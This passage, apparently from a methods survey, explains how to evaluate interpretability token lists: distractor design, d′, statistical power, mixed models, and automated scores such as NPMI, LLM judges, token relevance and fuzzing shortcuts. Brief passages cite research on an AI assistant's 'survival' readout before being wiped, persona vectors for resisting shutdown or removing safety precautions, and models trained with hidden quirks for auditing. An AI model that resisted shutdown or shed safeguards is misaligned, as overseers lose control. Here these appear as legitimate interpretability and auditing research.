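The beekeeping item would be much easier if the wrong options were "tax law", "volcanoes" and "opera", because "honey" alone would identify the answer. It would be harder with "insects", "farming" and "honey production". Someone could score 95% with the first kind of options and 50% with the second while understanding the lists equally well, so an accuracy figure means little unless the study reports how the wrong options were chosen.

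Guide Labs' fit ratings give a rough idea of how much the choice of distractors affects accuracy. If the ratings were normally distributed and independent, an Atlas label's lead over an embedding distractor would have a mean of 1.26 and a standard deviation of 1.66, so people who always chose the name they rated higher would be right 78% of the time. The same calculation gives 89% for the taxonomy distractors, which had lower ratings. The ratings were not really independent, so both percentages are approximate. The lists and correct answers are the same in both calculations, and only the distractors differ.

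A fixed rule for choosing intruders can also make the test harder for one method than for another. Chang and colleagues used the same rule for all three topic models, but CTM finds correlated topics. They suggest that some of its intruders came from topics closely related to the one being tested, which may partly explain its low scores. A comparison of the logit lens and the J-lens would have this problem if each lens supplied its own intruders, so using the same intruders for both would be fairer.

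A distractor can also be so similar to the listed words that it fits the list too. *Topic representation* (2018) took some of its intruders from the 11th to 100th words of the same topic, which is reasonable for testing whether the top words represent the topic better than the ones just below them. But on a list about drinks, the 11th word may be "juice", and someone who fails to pick it out from "tea" and "coffee" hasn't misunderstood the list.

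One practical rule is to choose as wrong options the concepts in the study whose directions have the highest cosine similarity to the one being tested. A second set of questions could use random concepts instead. If people do well with random concepts but poorly with similar ones, the list conveys a general subject but not the specific concept. Before the study, someone who knows the concepts but hasn't seen the lists should check that no two options mean the same thing. Each concept should also be the correct answer about equally often, so that people can't learn which options tend to be right.

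### Comparing tasks with different numbers of options

An accuracy of 60% is poor on a test with two options but good on a test with ten. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, provides a measure called d′ ("d prime") that puts both results on a common scale.

Suppose each option gives the participant an impression of how well it fits the list. Impressions vary randomly, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean is 0 for a distractor and d′ for the correct option, and the participant picks the option with the strongest impression. With two options, the difference between the impressions has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so

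P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z.

With m options, the correct one has to beat m − 1 distractors. If its impression is x, each distractor falls below it with probability Φ(x), and all of them do with probability Φ(x)^(m−1). Averaging over the possible values of x gives

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

where φ is the standard normal density and the integral runs over all values of x. This has no simple solution for most values of m, but a computer can easily calculate it:

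| d′ | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 1 | 76% | 55% | 34% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | 67% |
| 3 | 98% | 96% | 90% |

SAEExplainer's 87% accuracy with two options corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6, which would give roughly 55% accuracy with ten options. Neuronpedia's 62% corresponds to a d′ of 0.43.

The d′ formulas correct for the number of options but not for their difficulty, and they assume that all the distractors are equally hard and that people's impressions of the options are independent. If one of nine distractors is close to the right answer and the other eight are absurd, people are effectively choosing between two options, and the ten-option formula will overestimate d′. Word intrusion fits the model less well than the other designs because participants must infer the theme from the same words they are judging.

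Average accuracy can also hide differences between lists. If half the lists are perfectly clear and the other half are useless, accuracy with two options will be 75%. This corresponds to a d′ of 0.95, although no individual list has that d′.

Converting the two image models' results to d′ makes the reversal in their ranking look less certain. ResNet-50 scores 1.35 in the original test and 0.36 in the control, while ViT-B/32 scores 1.19 and 0.13. Subtracting the control scores puts ViT-B/32 only slightly ahead, at 1.06 to 0.99. But if elimination and understanding are independent clues that people combine optimally, the right calculation is to subtract the squares of the control scores from the squares of the original scores and take the square roots. ResNet-50 then leads again, by 1.30 to 1.18. The control experiment shows that a baseline is necessary, but it doesn't settle which model people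 understood better.

### Surface cues

The most obvious surface cue is the concept's own name. If the beekeeping list included "beekeeper", people could match it to "beekeeping" without reading the other words. A list that names the concept is very helpful as an explanation, but researchers can't tell from that item whether the other words mean anything to the reader. A comparison between two readouts might also depend only on which one included the name. Researchers could test each list with and without the name and its close variants. If removing them lowers accuracy from 90% to 40%, most of the correct answers depended on them.

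*Word Equations* (2020) used a related test, word intrusion, on embeddings. Participants looked for the intruder among five words, with or without the dimension's label as a hint. Like a heading, the hint lets people check each word against the label, so their accuracy with the hint is weak evidence about whether the words are coherent on their own.

Spelling can also give away the intruder. If a list consists of five versions of "primary", people can spot the intruder even in a language they don't know. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) told participants to ignore how words are written or pronounced and their grammatical function, and Chang and colleagues gave similar instructions. For token lists, merging spelling variants beforehand is safer than relying on participants to ignore them.

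The instruction to ignore grammar also suits token lists poorly, because some directions represent grammatical patterns. If a direction promotes past-tense verbs, its list might be "walked, sold, thought, built, sang". Participants could easily find an intruder such as "table" by grammar but would struggle to justify it by meaning, so those who followed the instruction might do badly on a list that describes its direction accurately. It is better to allow any kind of pattern and choose an intruder that doesn't stand out for irrelevant reasons such as length, capital letters or language.

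When people choose between texts, they may simply look for words from the list, so neither text should contain those words. For the "bug" direction from the Sparse Readout Prism, one text could be about ants in a kitchen and the other about a program that keeps crashing.

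## What a study with few participants can show

In the SAEExplainer test, three annotators gave 150 answers for each source of explanations, so its sample size could be given as 3 or 150. A test of token lists has three sample sizes: the number of people, the number of directions and the number of trials (single answers). Adding people supports claims about readers in general, and adding directions supports claims about the readout. Adding only trials makes the result more precise for the same people and lists.

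Suppose four colleagues each answer 250 questions about the J-lens lists for five directions and get 80% of the 1,000 right. That figure may be quite misleading despite its precision, because three of the five directions might have unusually clear lists, and another five from the same model might give 60%. Each colleague would also have seen every list 50 times, and would mostly be repeating an interpretation formed in the first few questions.

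### Ruling out guesswork

The least a study can show is that people weren't guessing. If each answer has a probability c of being right by chance, and the answers are independent, the probability of guessing at least k of n correctly is

P = Σ C(n, j) c^j (1 − c)^(n−j), summed over j from k to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j answers are right. By convention, researchers reject guessing as an explanation if this probability is below 5%. The test is one-sided because only scores above chance suggest that the list helped.

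| Questions | Options | Correct answers needed | Probability of guessing that many or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 1.1% |
| 20 | 2 | 15 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 2 | 59 | 4.4% |
| 20 | 4 | 9 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 1.3% |

With two options, eight out of ten narrowly fails, because guessing gives eight or more 5.5% of the time.

A score below the threshold doesn't show that people were guessing. Someone whose true accuracy is 70% will reach 9 out of 10 only 15% of the time, and 15 out of 20 only 42% of the time. These percentages are the test's power, the probability that it detects a real effect. Low power also inflates the results that pass. With ten questions, this person can pass only by scoring 90% or more, so every significant result overstates their accuracy by at least 20 percentage points.

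Small human studies of language technology often cannot reliably detect modest differences. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 117 comparisons from 41 conference papers in which people rated the output of a new system and an older one. Most used 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. In simulations with typical variation between raters and items, a study with three people rating 100 items could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, well above the 0.47-point advantage of the Atlas labels over human names.

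Guide Labs had more raters per concept, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* estimates that about 20 fully rated concepts would have given that comparison a power above 0.99. But that estimate applies to the average over concepts, and a claim about one list needs enough answers about that list. If three people each choose between two options for a list, all three will be right by guessing one time in eight.

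### An interval for accuracy

A confidence interval is more informative than a pass or a fail because it gives the range of true accuracies compatible with the result. If 15 of 20 answers are correct, the observed accuracy is 75% and the exact 95% interval runs from 50.9% to 91.3%. With a true accuracy of 50.9%, 15 or more correct answers would occur 2.5% of the time, and with a true accuracy of 91.3%, 15 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. This result is enough to reject guessing, but the readers' true accuracy could be barely better than chance or as high as 91.3%.

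Like the thresholds, this interval assumes independent answers. If one person answers all 20 questions, or all 20 are about the same list, the real uncertainty about readers or lists in general is larger.

### Many answers about the same list

A clear list makes everyone who sees it likely to answer correctly, and a bad one makes everyone likely to fail. The intraclass correlation, here written ρ, measures how alike the answers about one direction are. With m answers about each direction, the variance of the overall accuracy is larger than it would be for independent answers by the factor

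design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

Researchers mostly use this formula when they recruit whole groups, such as seminar groups. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values of ρ between 0 and 0.20. Answers about the same ten tokens probably have a higher ρ. Guide Labs' coherence ratings had an ICC of 0.43, so 0.3 is a plausible guess for a forced-choice study.

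Suppose a team can collect 800 answers. With 40 directions and 20 answers for each, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 800 answers are equivalent to about 800 / 6.7 ≈ 119 independent ones. With 80 directions and 10 answers for each, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the equivalent number rises to about 216. The last column of the table gives the width of a 95% interval if people are right 60% of the time.

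| Directions | Answers per direction | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 6.7 | 119 | 60% ± 8.8 points |
| 80 | 10 | 3.7 | 216 | 60% ± 6.5 points |
| 800 | 1 | 1 | 800 | 60% ± 3.4 points |

Recruiting more people for the study with 40 directions would hardly help. However many answers each direction gets, together they are equivalent to at most 40 / 0.3, or about 133, independent answers.

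This calculation leaves out clustering by participant. If eight people give the 800 answers, each contributes 100, and some will be better at the task than others. Even if ρ within a person is only 0.05, clustering by participant alone gives a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The formula handles one kind of grouping at a time, but each answer here belongs to both a person and a direction.

### Treating people and directions as samples

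A mixed model can account for both groupings at once. For a forced-choice task, a simple version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + u + v

Here p is the probability that a given person answers correctly about a given direction, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of a correct answer. β is the overall level, u is how much better or worse this person is than average, and v is how much easier or harder this direction is than average. The model treats the u's and v's as draws from two normal distributions and estimates the spread of each.

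Statisticians call u and v crossed random effects. They are random because the people and directions represent larger populations, and crossed because each person judges many directions and many people judge each direction. A statistical model that compares two readouts adds a term for the readout. It should also let the readout's effect vary between people and between directions, since the J-lens may improve the list for one direction and worsen it for another. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends adding such terms where they apply, unless the statistical model then fails to converge.

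Leaving directions out of the statistical model can produce significant results that contradict each other. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells an old thought experiment in which one experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests them on a group of people and finds a significantly higher score for the nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significantly higher score for the verbs. Each result may be correct for the words tested, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general. Two teams comparing the logit lens and the J-lens could contradict each other in the same way if each tested only ten directions. Repeating a study with the same ten directions and new people wouldn't show whether the result dep
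ends on those directions, which is why *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends new items as well as new participants.

More participants can't make up for too few items. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, consider a difference of half a standard deviation between two conditions that use different items. If there are eight items in total, and differences between items account for 30% of the variation in answers, their formula implies that power levels off at about 20% however many people take part. They mention a field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items.

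Judd and colleagues recommend using the same items in both conditions where possible, so that an item's general difficulty doesn't affect the comparison. They also show that, for the same number of answers per person, giving each participant different items always provides more statistical power than giving everyone the same ones. If 30 people answer 15 questions each, this means using 450 items instead of 15. The advice suits research on readouts particularly well because a sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of directions, whereas 450 photographs of faces might be hard to find.

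But with only one answer per direction, researchers can't tell which lists failed or whether two readers would agree about them. As a compromise, Judd and colleagues suggest dividing participants into several groups and giving each group its own set of items.

### Eight people matching image features

A small study by Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, illustrates both the strengths and the weaknesses of using few participants. The study checked an automatic score for how well SAE features in one image model match those in another. Eight colleagues and relatives volunteered and gave 2,063 answers in total. They played for as long as they liked, about 23 minutes on average.

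Participants saw images but no tokens. For each question, they saw the images that most strongly activated a feature in one model, then chose between two other sets of images, one from the supposedly matching feature in the other model and one from a random feature in that model.

| Features | Correct |
|---|---|
| Control, from SAEs trained without any alignment | 51.7% |
| From aligned SAEs, with a low score for the match | 58.6% |
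| From aligned SAEs, with a high score for the match | 66.5% |

Dhimoila and colleagues fitted a mixed model with crossed random effects for participants and features. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.195 for participants and 1.566 for features. If an average person had a 50% chance of being right about an average feature, someone one standard deviation better would have a 55% chance with that feature, while the average person would have an 83% chance with a feature one standard deviation easier.

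The feature therefore mattered far more than the participant, so eight people may well have been enough for this task. But they all came from the researchers' circle, and strangers might vary more. Eight people also give only a rough estimate of how much people differ. The 95% interval for the participants' standard deviation is 0.091 to 0.444.

The number of different features matters more, and Dhimoila and colleagues don't report it. They estimated that the odds of a correct answer were 1.50 times as high for the high-scoring features as for the low-scoring ones, with a 95% interval from 1.24 to 1.81. This interval looks too narrow. The estimated uncertainty in the difference is 0.097 on the log-odds scale. If all of the roughly 688 answers in each group had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.11, and the large variation between features should make it even higher.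 The software may have used an approximation that understates uncertainty.

One can estimate how much this might matter. If each group had contained 100 features, the choice of features alone would have added

√(2 × 1.566² / 100) = 0.22

to the standard error, even with unlimited answers about each feature. The interval for the odds ratio of 1.50 would then run from about 0.97 to 2.3, which includes no difference at all. The contrast between high-scoring and control features is more secure. Its odds ratio of 2.75 would have an interval from about 1.8 to 4.2.

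The team's choice of features limits the result further. The team scored each feature by how accurately a simple classifier built on it in one model worked when transferred to the other, and tested only features with a transfer accuracy above 0.9 or below 0.2. The study is reasonable evidence that people notice the difference between very good matches and unaligned features. It doesn't show whether a score of 0.6 is visibly better than one of 0.5, or how well the same people would have done with token lists.

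### Ten people judging disputed images

Selecting trials can also mislead if researchers keep only those on which two methods disagree. *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) uses a vision model's Jacobian to measure how different two images look to people. The measure is called the Jacobian Lens Distance, but it has no vocabulary and produces no tokens.

Ten participants completed 40 trials. In each, they saw an original image and two distorted versions, then chose the version closer to the original or answered that they couldn't tell. The team had picked trials on which image similarity measures disagreed. JLD agreed with the majority of participants on 24 of 28 trials with an untied majority. DISTS, an established measure, agreed on 14 of 26.

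The team sensibly counted majorities instead of individual answers, so the sample size is 28 for JLD and 26 for DISTS rather than nearly 400. The exact 95% intervals are 67% to 96% for JLD and 33% to 73% for DISTS. If these trials are a fair sample of the disputed cases, JLD clearly does better than chance on them, but DISTS may not.

However, 24 out of 28 isn't an estimate of how often JLD is right in general. Saini and colleagues also tested both measures on 699,534 pairs of distorted images from public databases, using existing ratings from other people. JLD agreed with those ratings for 90.0% of pairs and DISTS for 88.4%. The gap was larger in the small study, about 32 points rather than 1.6, because that study left out the cases on which the measures agreed.

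The same thing would happen with token lists. Suppose readers can identify the concept from both the J-lens list and the logit lens list for 850 of 1,000 directions, and from neither list for 90. For the remaining 60, only one list works: the J-lens list for 40 and the logit lens list for 20. The J-lens would lead by 67% to 33% in a study of those 60 directions, but by only 89% to 87% over all 1,000. Studying only the directions where the lists differ is an efficient way to find out which method is better, but it greatly exaggerates the difference.

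Sixteen of the 40 trials used image pairs that already had ratings, and the majority of the ten participants agreed with those ratings every time. Ten people therefore seem to be enough for judgments like these. JLD was right on 12 of these trials and DISTS on 4. These counts are probably one result reported twice, because they add up to 16, as they would if exactly one measure was right on each trial. Coin tosses would get 12 or more of the 16 right 3.8% of the time. This passes the one-sided test at the usual 5% threshold, but a two-sided test, which doesn't assume in advance which measure is better, would give 7.7%.

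### A plan for testing one readout

The following illustrative plan tests whether J-lens lists help lay readers predict the effect of steering, and whether they help more than logit lens lists. A real study would need a pilot to check the plan's numbers.

The team draws 240 SAE features at random from one middle layer of an open model, so that the conclusions aren't limited to features that look interesting. The team then sorts these into 120 pairs, matching features whose directions are as similar as possible. For each feature, the model continues a neutral prompt with that feature turned up. In each question, a participant sees an explanation of one feature and the continuations for both features in the pair, and picks the continuation that goes with the explanation.

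Each continuation is the right answer for one feature in its pair and the wrong answer for the other. If the questions use both features equally often, people with no useful information will average 50%, even if they favor the stranger or better-written text. The team prevents the model from writing any word on the pair's token lists, so participants can't simply look for the same words.

There are four conditions:

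- **J-lens list:** the ten highest-scoring tokens for the feature, after merging spelling variants.
- **Logit lens list:** ten tokens for the same feature, cleaned by the same rules.
- **Random-direction list:** ten J-lens tokens for a random direction, drawn to vary in the same way as the model's activations.
- **Example texts:** three short passages that strongly activate the feature.

The team uses the random-direction lists to check whether anything besides the explanation gives away the answer. It uses the example texts to compare the token lists with the evidence that raters of SAE features usually see. The example texts may have an unfair advantage because they contain too many words to block, so the team treats this comparison as secondary.

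Thirty-two adults without a background in machine learning answer 60 questions each, 15 per condition, in random order. Nobody sees a pair twice. The questionnaire has 16 versions, each given to two people, so that every feature appears equally often in every condition. This gives 1,920 answers, or four for each pair in each condition.

The team sets the exclusion rules before collecting any answers. It replaces participants who miss more than one of four very easy catch questions, and gives their replacements the same version of the questionnaire. It replaces a pair if an automatic check finds that either continuation just repeats a phrase. It never removes a pair for having an unreadable list, because the study also measures how many lists are unreadable.

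The team then pre-registers the analysis by publishing a dated description of it before the study begins. The first test compares J-lens lists with random-direction lists, using a mixed model with participants and pairs as crossed random effects. If the J-lens lists do significantly better, the second test compares them with logit-lens lists. Testing in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure keeps the chance of any false positive in the two tests at 5%. For the second test, the team also reports the average within-pair difference in accuracy in percentage points, which are easier to interpret than odds.

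To estimate the precision of that difference, suppose accuracy is about 70%, so a single answer has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If a quarter of this comes from some pairs being easier than others, it cancels out, because both lenses face the same pairs, and about 0.16 remains. Suppose also that the J-lens's advantage varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points. Ignoring differences between people in how much the J-lens helps them, the standard error is

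√((2 × 0.16 / 4 + 0.2²) / 120) = 0.032

The 2 is there because the comparison involves two lenses, and the 4 is the number of answers per pair for each lens. With this standard error, the study has about 80% power to detect a difference of 9 points. With only 30 pairs, the standard error would be at least √(0.2² / 30) = 0.037 even with unlimited participants. Thirty-two people and 120 pairs therefore give a smaller standard error than any number of people and 30 pairs.

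If the difference isn't significant, the team can't conclude that the lenses are equally good, because the study may have been too small to tell them apart. To claim equivalence, the team has to choose a margin in advance, which is the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. With a margin of 10 points, the lenses count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −10 and 10. (A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.) In this design, the interval extends about 5.2 points either side of the observed difference, so the observed difference must be smaller than 4.8 points in either direction for the lenses to count as equivalent. If the lenses are equally good, the study has an 87% chance of showing that they are equivalent.

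In the earlier comparison of Gated and standard SAEs, the 90% interval for the difference ran from 0 to 0.26 points in the Gated SAE's favour. The two types would therefore count as equivalent with a margin of 0.3 points but not with a margin of 0.2. With either margin, the interval supports the weaker claim that Gated features were no less interpretable.

A margin of 10 points would also be too wide if the lists barely helped. If J-lens lists gave 58% accuracy and random-direction lists gave 50%, logit-lens lists that didn't help readers at all would be only 8 points behind the J-lens lists. The plan therefore allows a claim of equivalence only if both lenses beat the random-direction lists by more than 10 points.

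## How automatic scores judge token lists

Under the plan above, comparing two lenses at one layer of one model would take 32 people and 1,920 answers. A sparse autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features, so most researchers score explanations automatically instead. Some scores come from counting words in a large collection of text. For others, a language model rates the list, matches it to a concept or marks each token as relevant or irrelevant. The same list can get a good score by one method and a bad score by another.

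### How often the words occur together

Topic-model researchers have long scored word lists by how often the words appear in the same passages. A common measure is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] / (−log P(a, b))

P(a) is the share of passages in a reference collection that contain word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both words. NPMI is 1 if the words only appear together, 0 if they appear together as often as they would by chance, and −1 if they never appear together. A list's score is usually the average NPMI over all its pairs of words.

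If "tea" appears in 100 of 10,000 passages and "coffee" in 200, chance alone would put both words in about 2 passages. If they appear together in 50, the ratio inside the logarithm is 25, and NPMI is log 25 / (−log 0.005) = 0.61. If "lawsuit" appears with each of them as often as chance predicts, both of its pairs score 0, and the list "tea, coffee, lawsuit" averages 0.61 / 3 = 0.20. If "soda" replaces "lawsuit" and appears in 50 passages, 10 of them with "tea" and 10 with "coffee", the new pairs score 0.43 and 0.33, and the average rises to 0.46.

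NPMI works well for lists like this one, whose words share a subject, but token lists often have other kinds of pattern. "Walked, sold, thought, built, sang" would score close to zero, because sharing a tense doesn't make verbs more likely to appear in the same passages. Lists that mix languages also score badly. De Schamphelaere and colleagues applied the J-lens to an activation from a transcript in which an AI assistant is about to be wiped. The top five tokens were "survival", "strategies" and three Chinese words for surviving or saving oneself. A reader of both languages would see the theme at once, but these words would rarely share a passage in an English reference collection.

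Spelling variants can raise or lower the score. If the researcher converts everything to lower case but doesn't merge duplicates, "primary", "Primary" and "PRIMARY" become the same word. A word's NPMI with itself is always 1, so the list gets a perfect score for repeating one word. If the researcher keeps the capitals, the three forms may seldom appear in the same passage, and the list could score below zero.

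NPMI also takes no account of the direction, so it measures only coherence.

### A judge that knows the name

A language model can recognise grammatical patterns and translations in a token list, and it can compare the list with the concept the direction is supposed to represent. Guide Labs uses a score of this kind, called known concept alignment, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Unlike the lifted-word study, the paper tests the tokens that Steerling-8B's own directions promote.

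For each concept in a random sample, the judge, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct, gets the top tokens, the concept's name and a one-sentence description of the concept. It rates how well the tokens fit the concept from 1 (they don't represent it at all) to 5 (most relate to it directly). The score is the average rating, which was 3.77 for Steerling-8B.

Showing the judge the concept's name makes its task easier, just as a heading does for human readers. The instructions also encourage a generous reading by counting proper nouns, abbreviations and parts of words as relevant. Their example for the concept "academic publishers" is "Penguin", "Wiley", "ISBN", "paperback" and "imprint". This is reasonable, because each word is related to publishers. But a person who saw only these five words would probably say "publishing" or "books", and would have little reason to say "academic". The judge could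 give this list a 5 even though it doesn't convey "academic".

(The instructions also tell the judge that a human assigned the label, although a language model wrote the Atlas labels. It is hard to say whether this makes any difference to the ratings.)

The score of 3.77 would be easier to interpret if we knew how the judge rates the same tokens under the wrong names, but the score's definition doesn't include this comparison.

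The score is more informative for comparing models. Guide Labs trained a series of smaller models with the same design and found that alignment rose with training compute. The number of training tokens mattered more than model size. Extrapolating from the smaller models predicted a score of 3.87 for Steerling-8B, close to the actual 3.77. This trend would appear even if the judge were equally generous to every model, so it is better evidence than any single model's score. It suggests that concept directions promote more relevant words as training continues, even though the training objective doesn't directly require this.

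### Choosing from ten concepts

Making a judge choose between names prevents lenient grading from raising the score. In the ten-way test by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had to choose which of ten numbered concepts a steering vector represented, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

The team made two kinds of steering vector for Qwen3.6-27B, all at layer 42. The first kind used 500 concepts from AxBench, of which 334 concern ordinary text and the rest code or mathematics. Each vector was the average activation over 48 texts that express the concept minus the average over 48 that don't. For the second kind, the team trained vectors for 119 persona behaviours, such as narcissism or resisting shutdown, using pairs of statements, one that such a persona would make and one that it wouldn't.

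The main aim was to test a new method, in which a copy of Qwen learns to write texts that strongly activate any direction it receives. The J-lens was one of the comparisons. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

| What the judge's evidence came from | Text concepts (334) | Code concepts (128) | Maths concepts (38) | Personas (119) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight labelled texts about the concept | 99.4 | 82.8 | 50.0 | 99.2 |
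| Eight generated texts | 95.8 | 69.5 | 42.1 | 83.7 |
| Ten J-lens tokens, summarised | 85.3 | 48.4 | 23.7 | 71.4 |
| Eight passages found by searching a corpus | 61.4 | 21.1 | 31.6 | 51.3 |

Given the same prompt and vector, Qwen before training produced texts that led to correct choices only 19.5% of the time for the text concepts and 13.2% for the personas.

The J-lens result looks encouraging for token lists, because ten tokens led to the right text concept far more often than eight passages found by searching ten million tokens of web text. The comparison with the generated texts slightly disadvantages the J-lens, which provides one reading instead of eight texts, but even a single generated text led to 93.7% correct choices.

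The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, first summarized the ten tokens in short prose without seeing the options. It then chose a concept based on that summary rather than directly from the token list. The test involved no people, and its result depends on both the summary and the choice.

The summary could make the correct option easier or harder to choose. For the AxBench concept "imperative phrases and calls to action", the J-lens gave "captivating", "thrilling", "insightful", "unforgettable" and six similar words, and the judge chose "instances of the word 'show'". A person with only the list and the ten options might have thought of advertising and chosen correctly, but a summary about exciting experiences would have made that harder. A judge given the concept's name, as in known concept alignment, might have rated the list fairly well, since advertisements often use such words.

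Another test in the same paper suggests how much a summary can add to a token list. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used 102 short passages that hint at a concept without naming it, such as one about a telegram and a ration book, where the concept is war. The word for the concept was among the J-lens's top ten tokens for 10.8% of passages. When Claude Sonnet 5 summarised the tokens and then judged whether the summary named the concept, the figure was 20.6%, after subtracting the rate at which it accepted a different passage's concept. For quiz questions with an unstated intermediate step, the corresponding figures were 20.7% and 23.9%. These were readouts of activations, not of fixed directions, but they show that a summary can name a concept when none of the tokens do. The researchers also note that Claude was judging its own summaries, and that any resulting bias would favour the lens.

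The score also depends on the wrong options offered to the judge. For the AxBench vectors, all nine came from the same genre as the right one. Vectors within a genre were quite similar, with a median cosine of 0.73, because they shared the same texts without the concept. The J-lens must therefore have picked up something specific to each concept. But the "text" genre is broad enough to include both plant viruses and calls to action, so a judge could tell many of its concepts apart with only a general idea of the subject.

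The persona test was stricter in one way, because it offered five behaviours, each with its opposite, and recognising the topic wasn't enough to choose the right one. For a vector representing a wish to remove safety precautions to be more helpful, the J-lens tokens included "freedom", "restrictions", "efficiency" and "maximizing". The judge chose the opposite behaviour, endorsing oversight. The tokens made the subject clear, but "freedom" and "restrictions" could appear in an argument for either side.

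For mathematics, even eight labelled texts led to the right concept only half the time, so much of the J-lens's low score there probably comes from options that are hard to tell apart rather than from bad lists. Any forced-choice test of token lists needs a similar check that someone with ideal evidence could answer the questions.

Content filters also affected the choice of judge, a problem that studies with people don't have. The team used Claude Sonnet 5 for most of the paper's other tests, but in a trial run its filter blocked 66% of the sets of generated texts for AxBench. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked none. If a team leaves out blocked items, its score covers only the concepts that the filter classifies as harmless.

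### Counting relevant tokens

Some researchers test readouts on models they have trained to have an unusual habit or belief, because they then know what the readout should find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced a score for this purpose, called token relevance, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

The researchers ran the original model and the specially trained one on 10,000 unrelated texts and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Averaging these differences at each of the first five positions gave five directions per model. They then extracted the top 20 tokens for each direction. They told the judge, GPT-5 mini, what the model had been trained to do and gave it a list of the most frequent words in the training data. GPT-5 mini marked each token as relevant or not. The score is the highest share of relevant tokens at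 any of the five positions.

The team tried the logit lens and a method called Patchscope, which inserts the direction into a prompt about repeating words and records what the model predicts next. With Patchscope, between 20% and 80% of the tokens were relevant, depending on the model and the type of training. The logit lens did worse. One model was trained to favor cats using only sequences of numbers, and its Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

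Taking the best of five positions raises the score even when a readout contains nothing useful. If each token had a 5% chance of looking relevant by accident, a single list would average 5%, but the best of five independent lists would average about 11%. The team sensibly accounted for this by calculating the same score for ordinary activations from both models.

A list can have a high share of relevant tokens even if a reader couldn't work out from it what the training was about. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options", "investments" and "high". A judge who knows about the training will mark all of these as relevant, but a reader who doesn't know would guess that it involved finance and probably miss that the advice was bad.

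Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used a related measure to test the logit lens and the J-lens. They trained small OLMo and Gemma models to have one of three quirks: believing false claims about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. For each quirk they used up to seven training methods, and adjusted the training so the models showed the quirk about equally often.

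They added up the probabilities of the relevant tokens among the top 100 instead of counting those tokens, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose a list of 20 tokens has "submarine" at 30% and nothing else relevant. The share of relevant tokens is 5%, but their total probability is 30%. If the list instead has ten naval words at 0.5% each, the share is 50% and the total probability is only 5%. A reader would find the theme more easily in the second list, so the share is a better measure for a list shown without probabilities.

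In this study, too, the judge was told the quirk and scored the tokens directly. For two other methods, activation steering and activation oracles, a language model that hadn't been told the quirk first had to guess it. The team also measured a noise floor, the score an irrelevant list would get, by applying the judge for each quirk to models with the other quirks. Known concept alignment lacks this comparison with wrong names. When the team compared models trained with and without unrelated data mixed in, many of the logit lens scores were below the noise floor.

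The scores above the floor varied widely between training methods, although the models behaved alike. No method consistently scored highest. For the submarine quirk, replacing the training data with synthetic data lowered the logit lens scores. Scores also tended to fall when a model learned the quirk from the outputs of a model from the other family. The J-lens scores followed much the same pattern as the logit lens scores, partly because the team took the best of three layers and the two lenses are identical at the last one.

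Minder and colleagues warn that narrow training leaves unrealistically strong traces. When they mixed in just one unrelated text for every ten training texts, the share of relevant tokens fell considerably. A low relevance score is therefore weak evidence that a model has no quirk, and a comparison of two readouts on models trained in one way may not hold for models trained differently.

### Scoring well without the explanation

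The scores so far can be too high because of what the judge knows, and a score can also be misleading because of how researchers build the test questions. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined written explanations of SAE features and neurons and asked how well a simple rule could do if it ignored the explanation.

The main example is a test called fuzzing, in which a language model reads an explanation and a short text with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The right answer is yes if the feature is active in the text and no if it isn't. The score is balanced accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5.

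Chen looked at 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The active texts were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the feature was most active on the ninth token, because the software had cut the text around that point. The ninth token was therefore nearly always marked in active texts and hardly ever in inactive ones. Active texts also had fewer marks, with an average of 1.9 compared with 3.6 in inactive texts.

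| How the answers were produced | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models that read the explanation | 0.838 |
| Yes if the ninth token is marked | 0.979 |
| Judging only by the number of marks | 0.969 |

The best possible score for a rule that looks only at the marks depends on how much the marks differ between the two kinds of text:

highest balanced accuracy = ½ (1 + TV)

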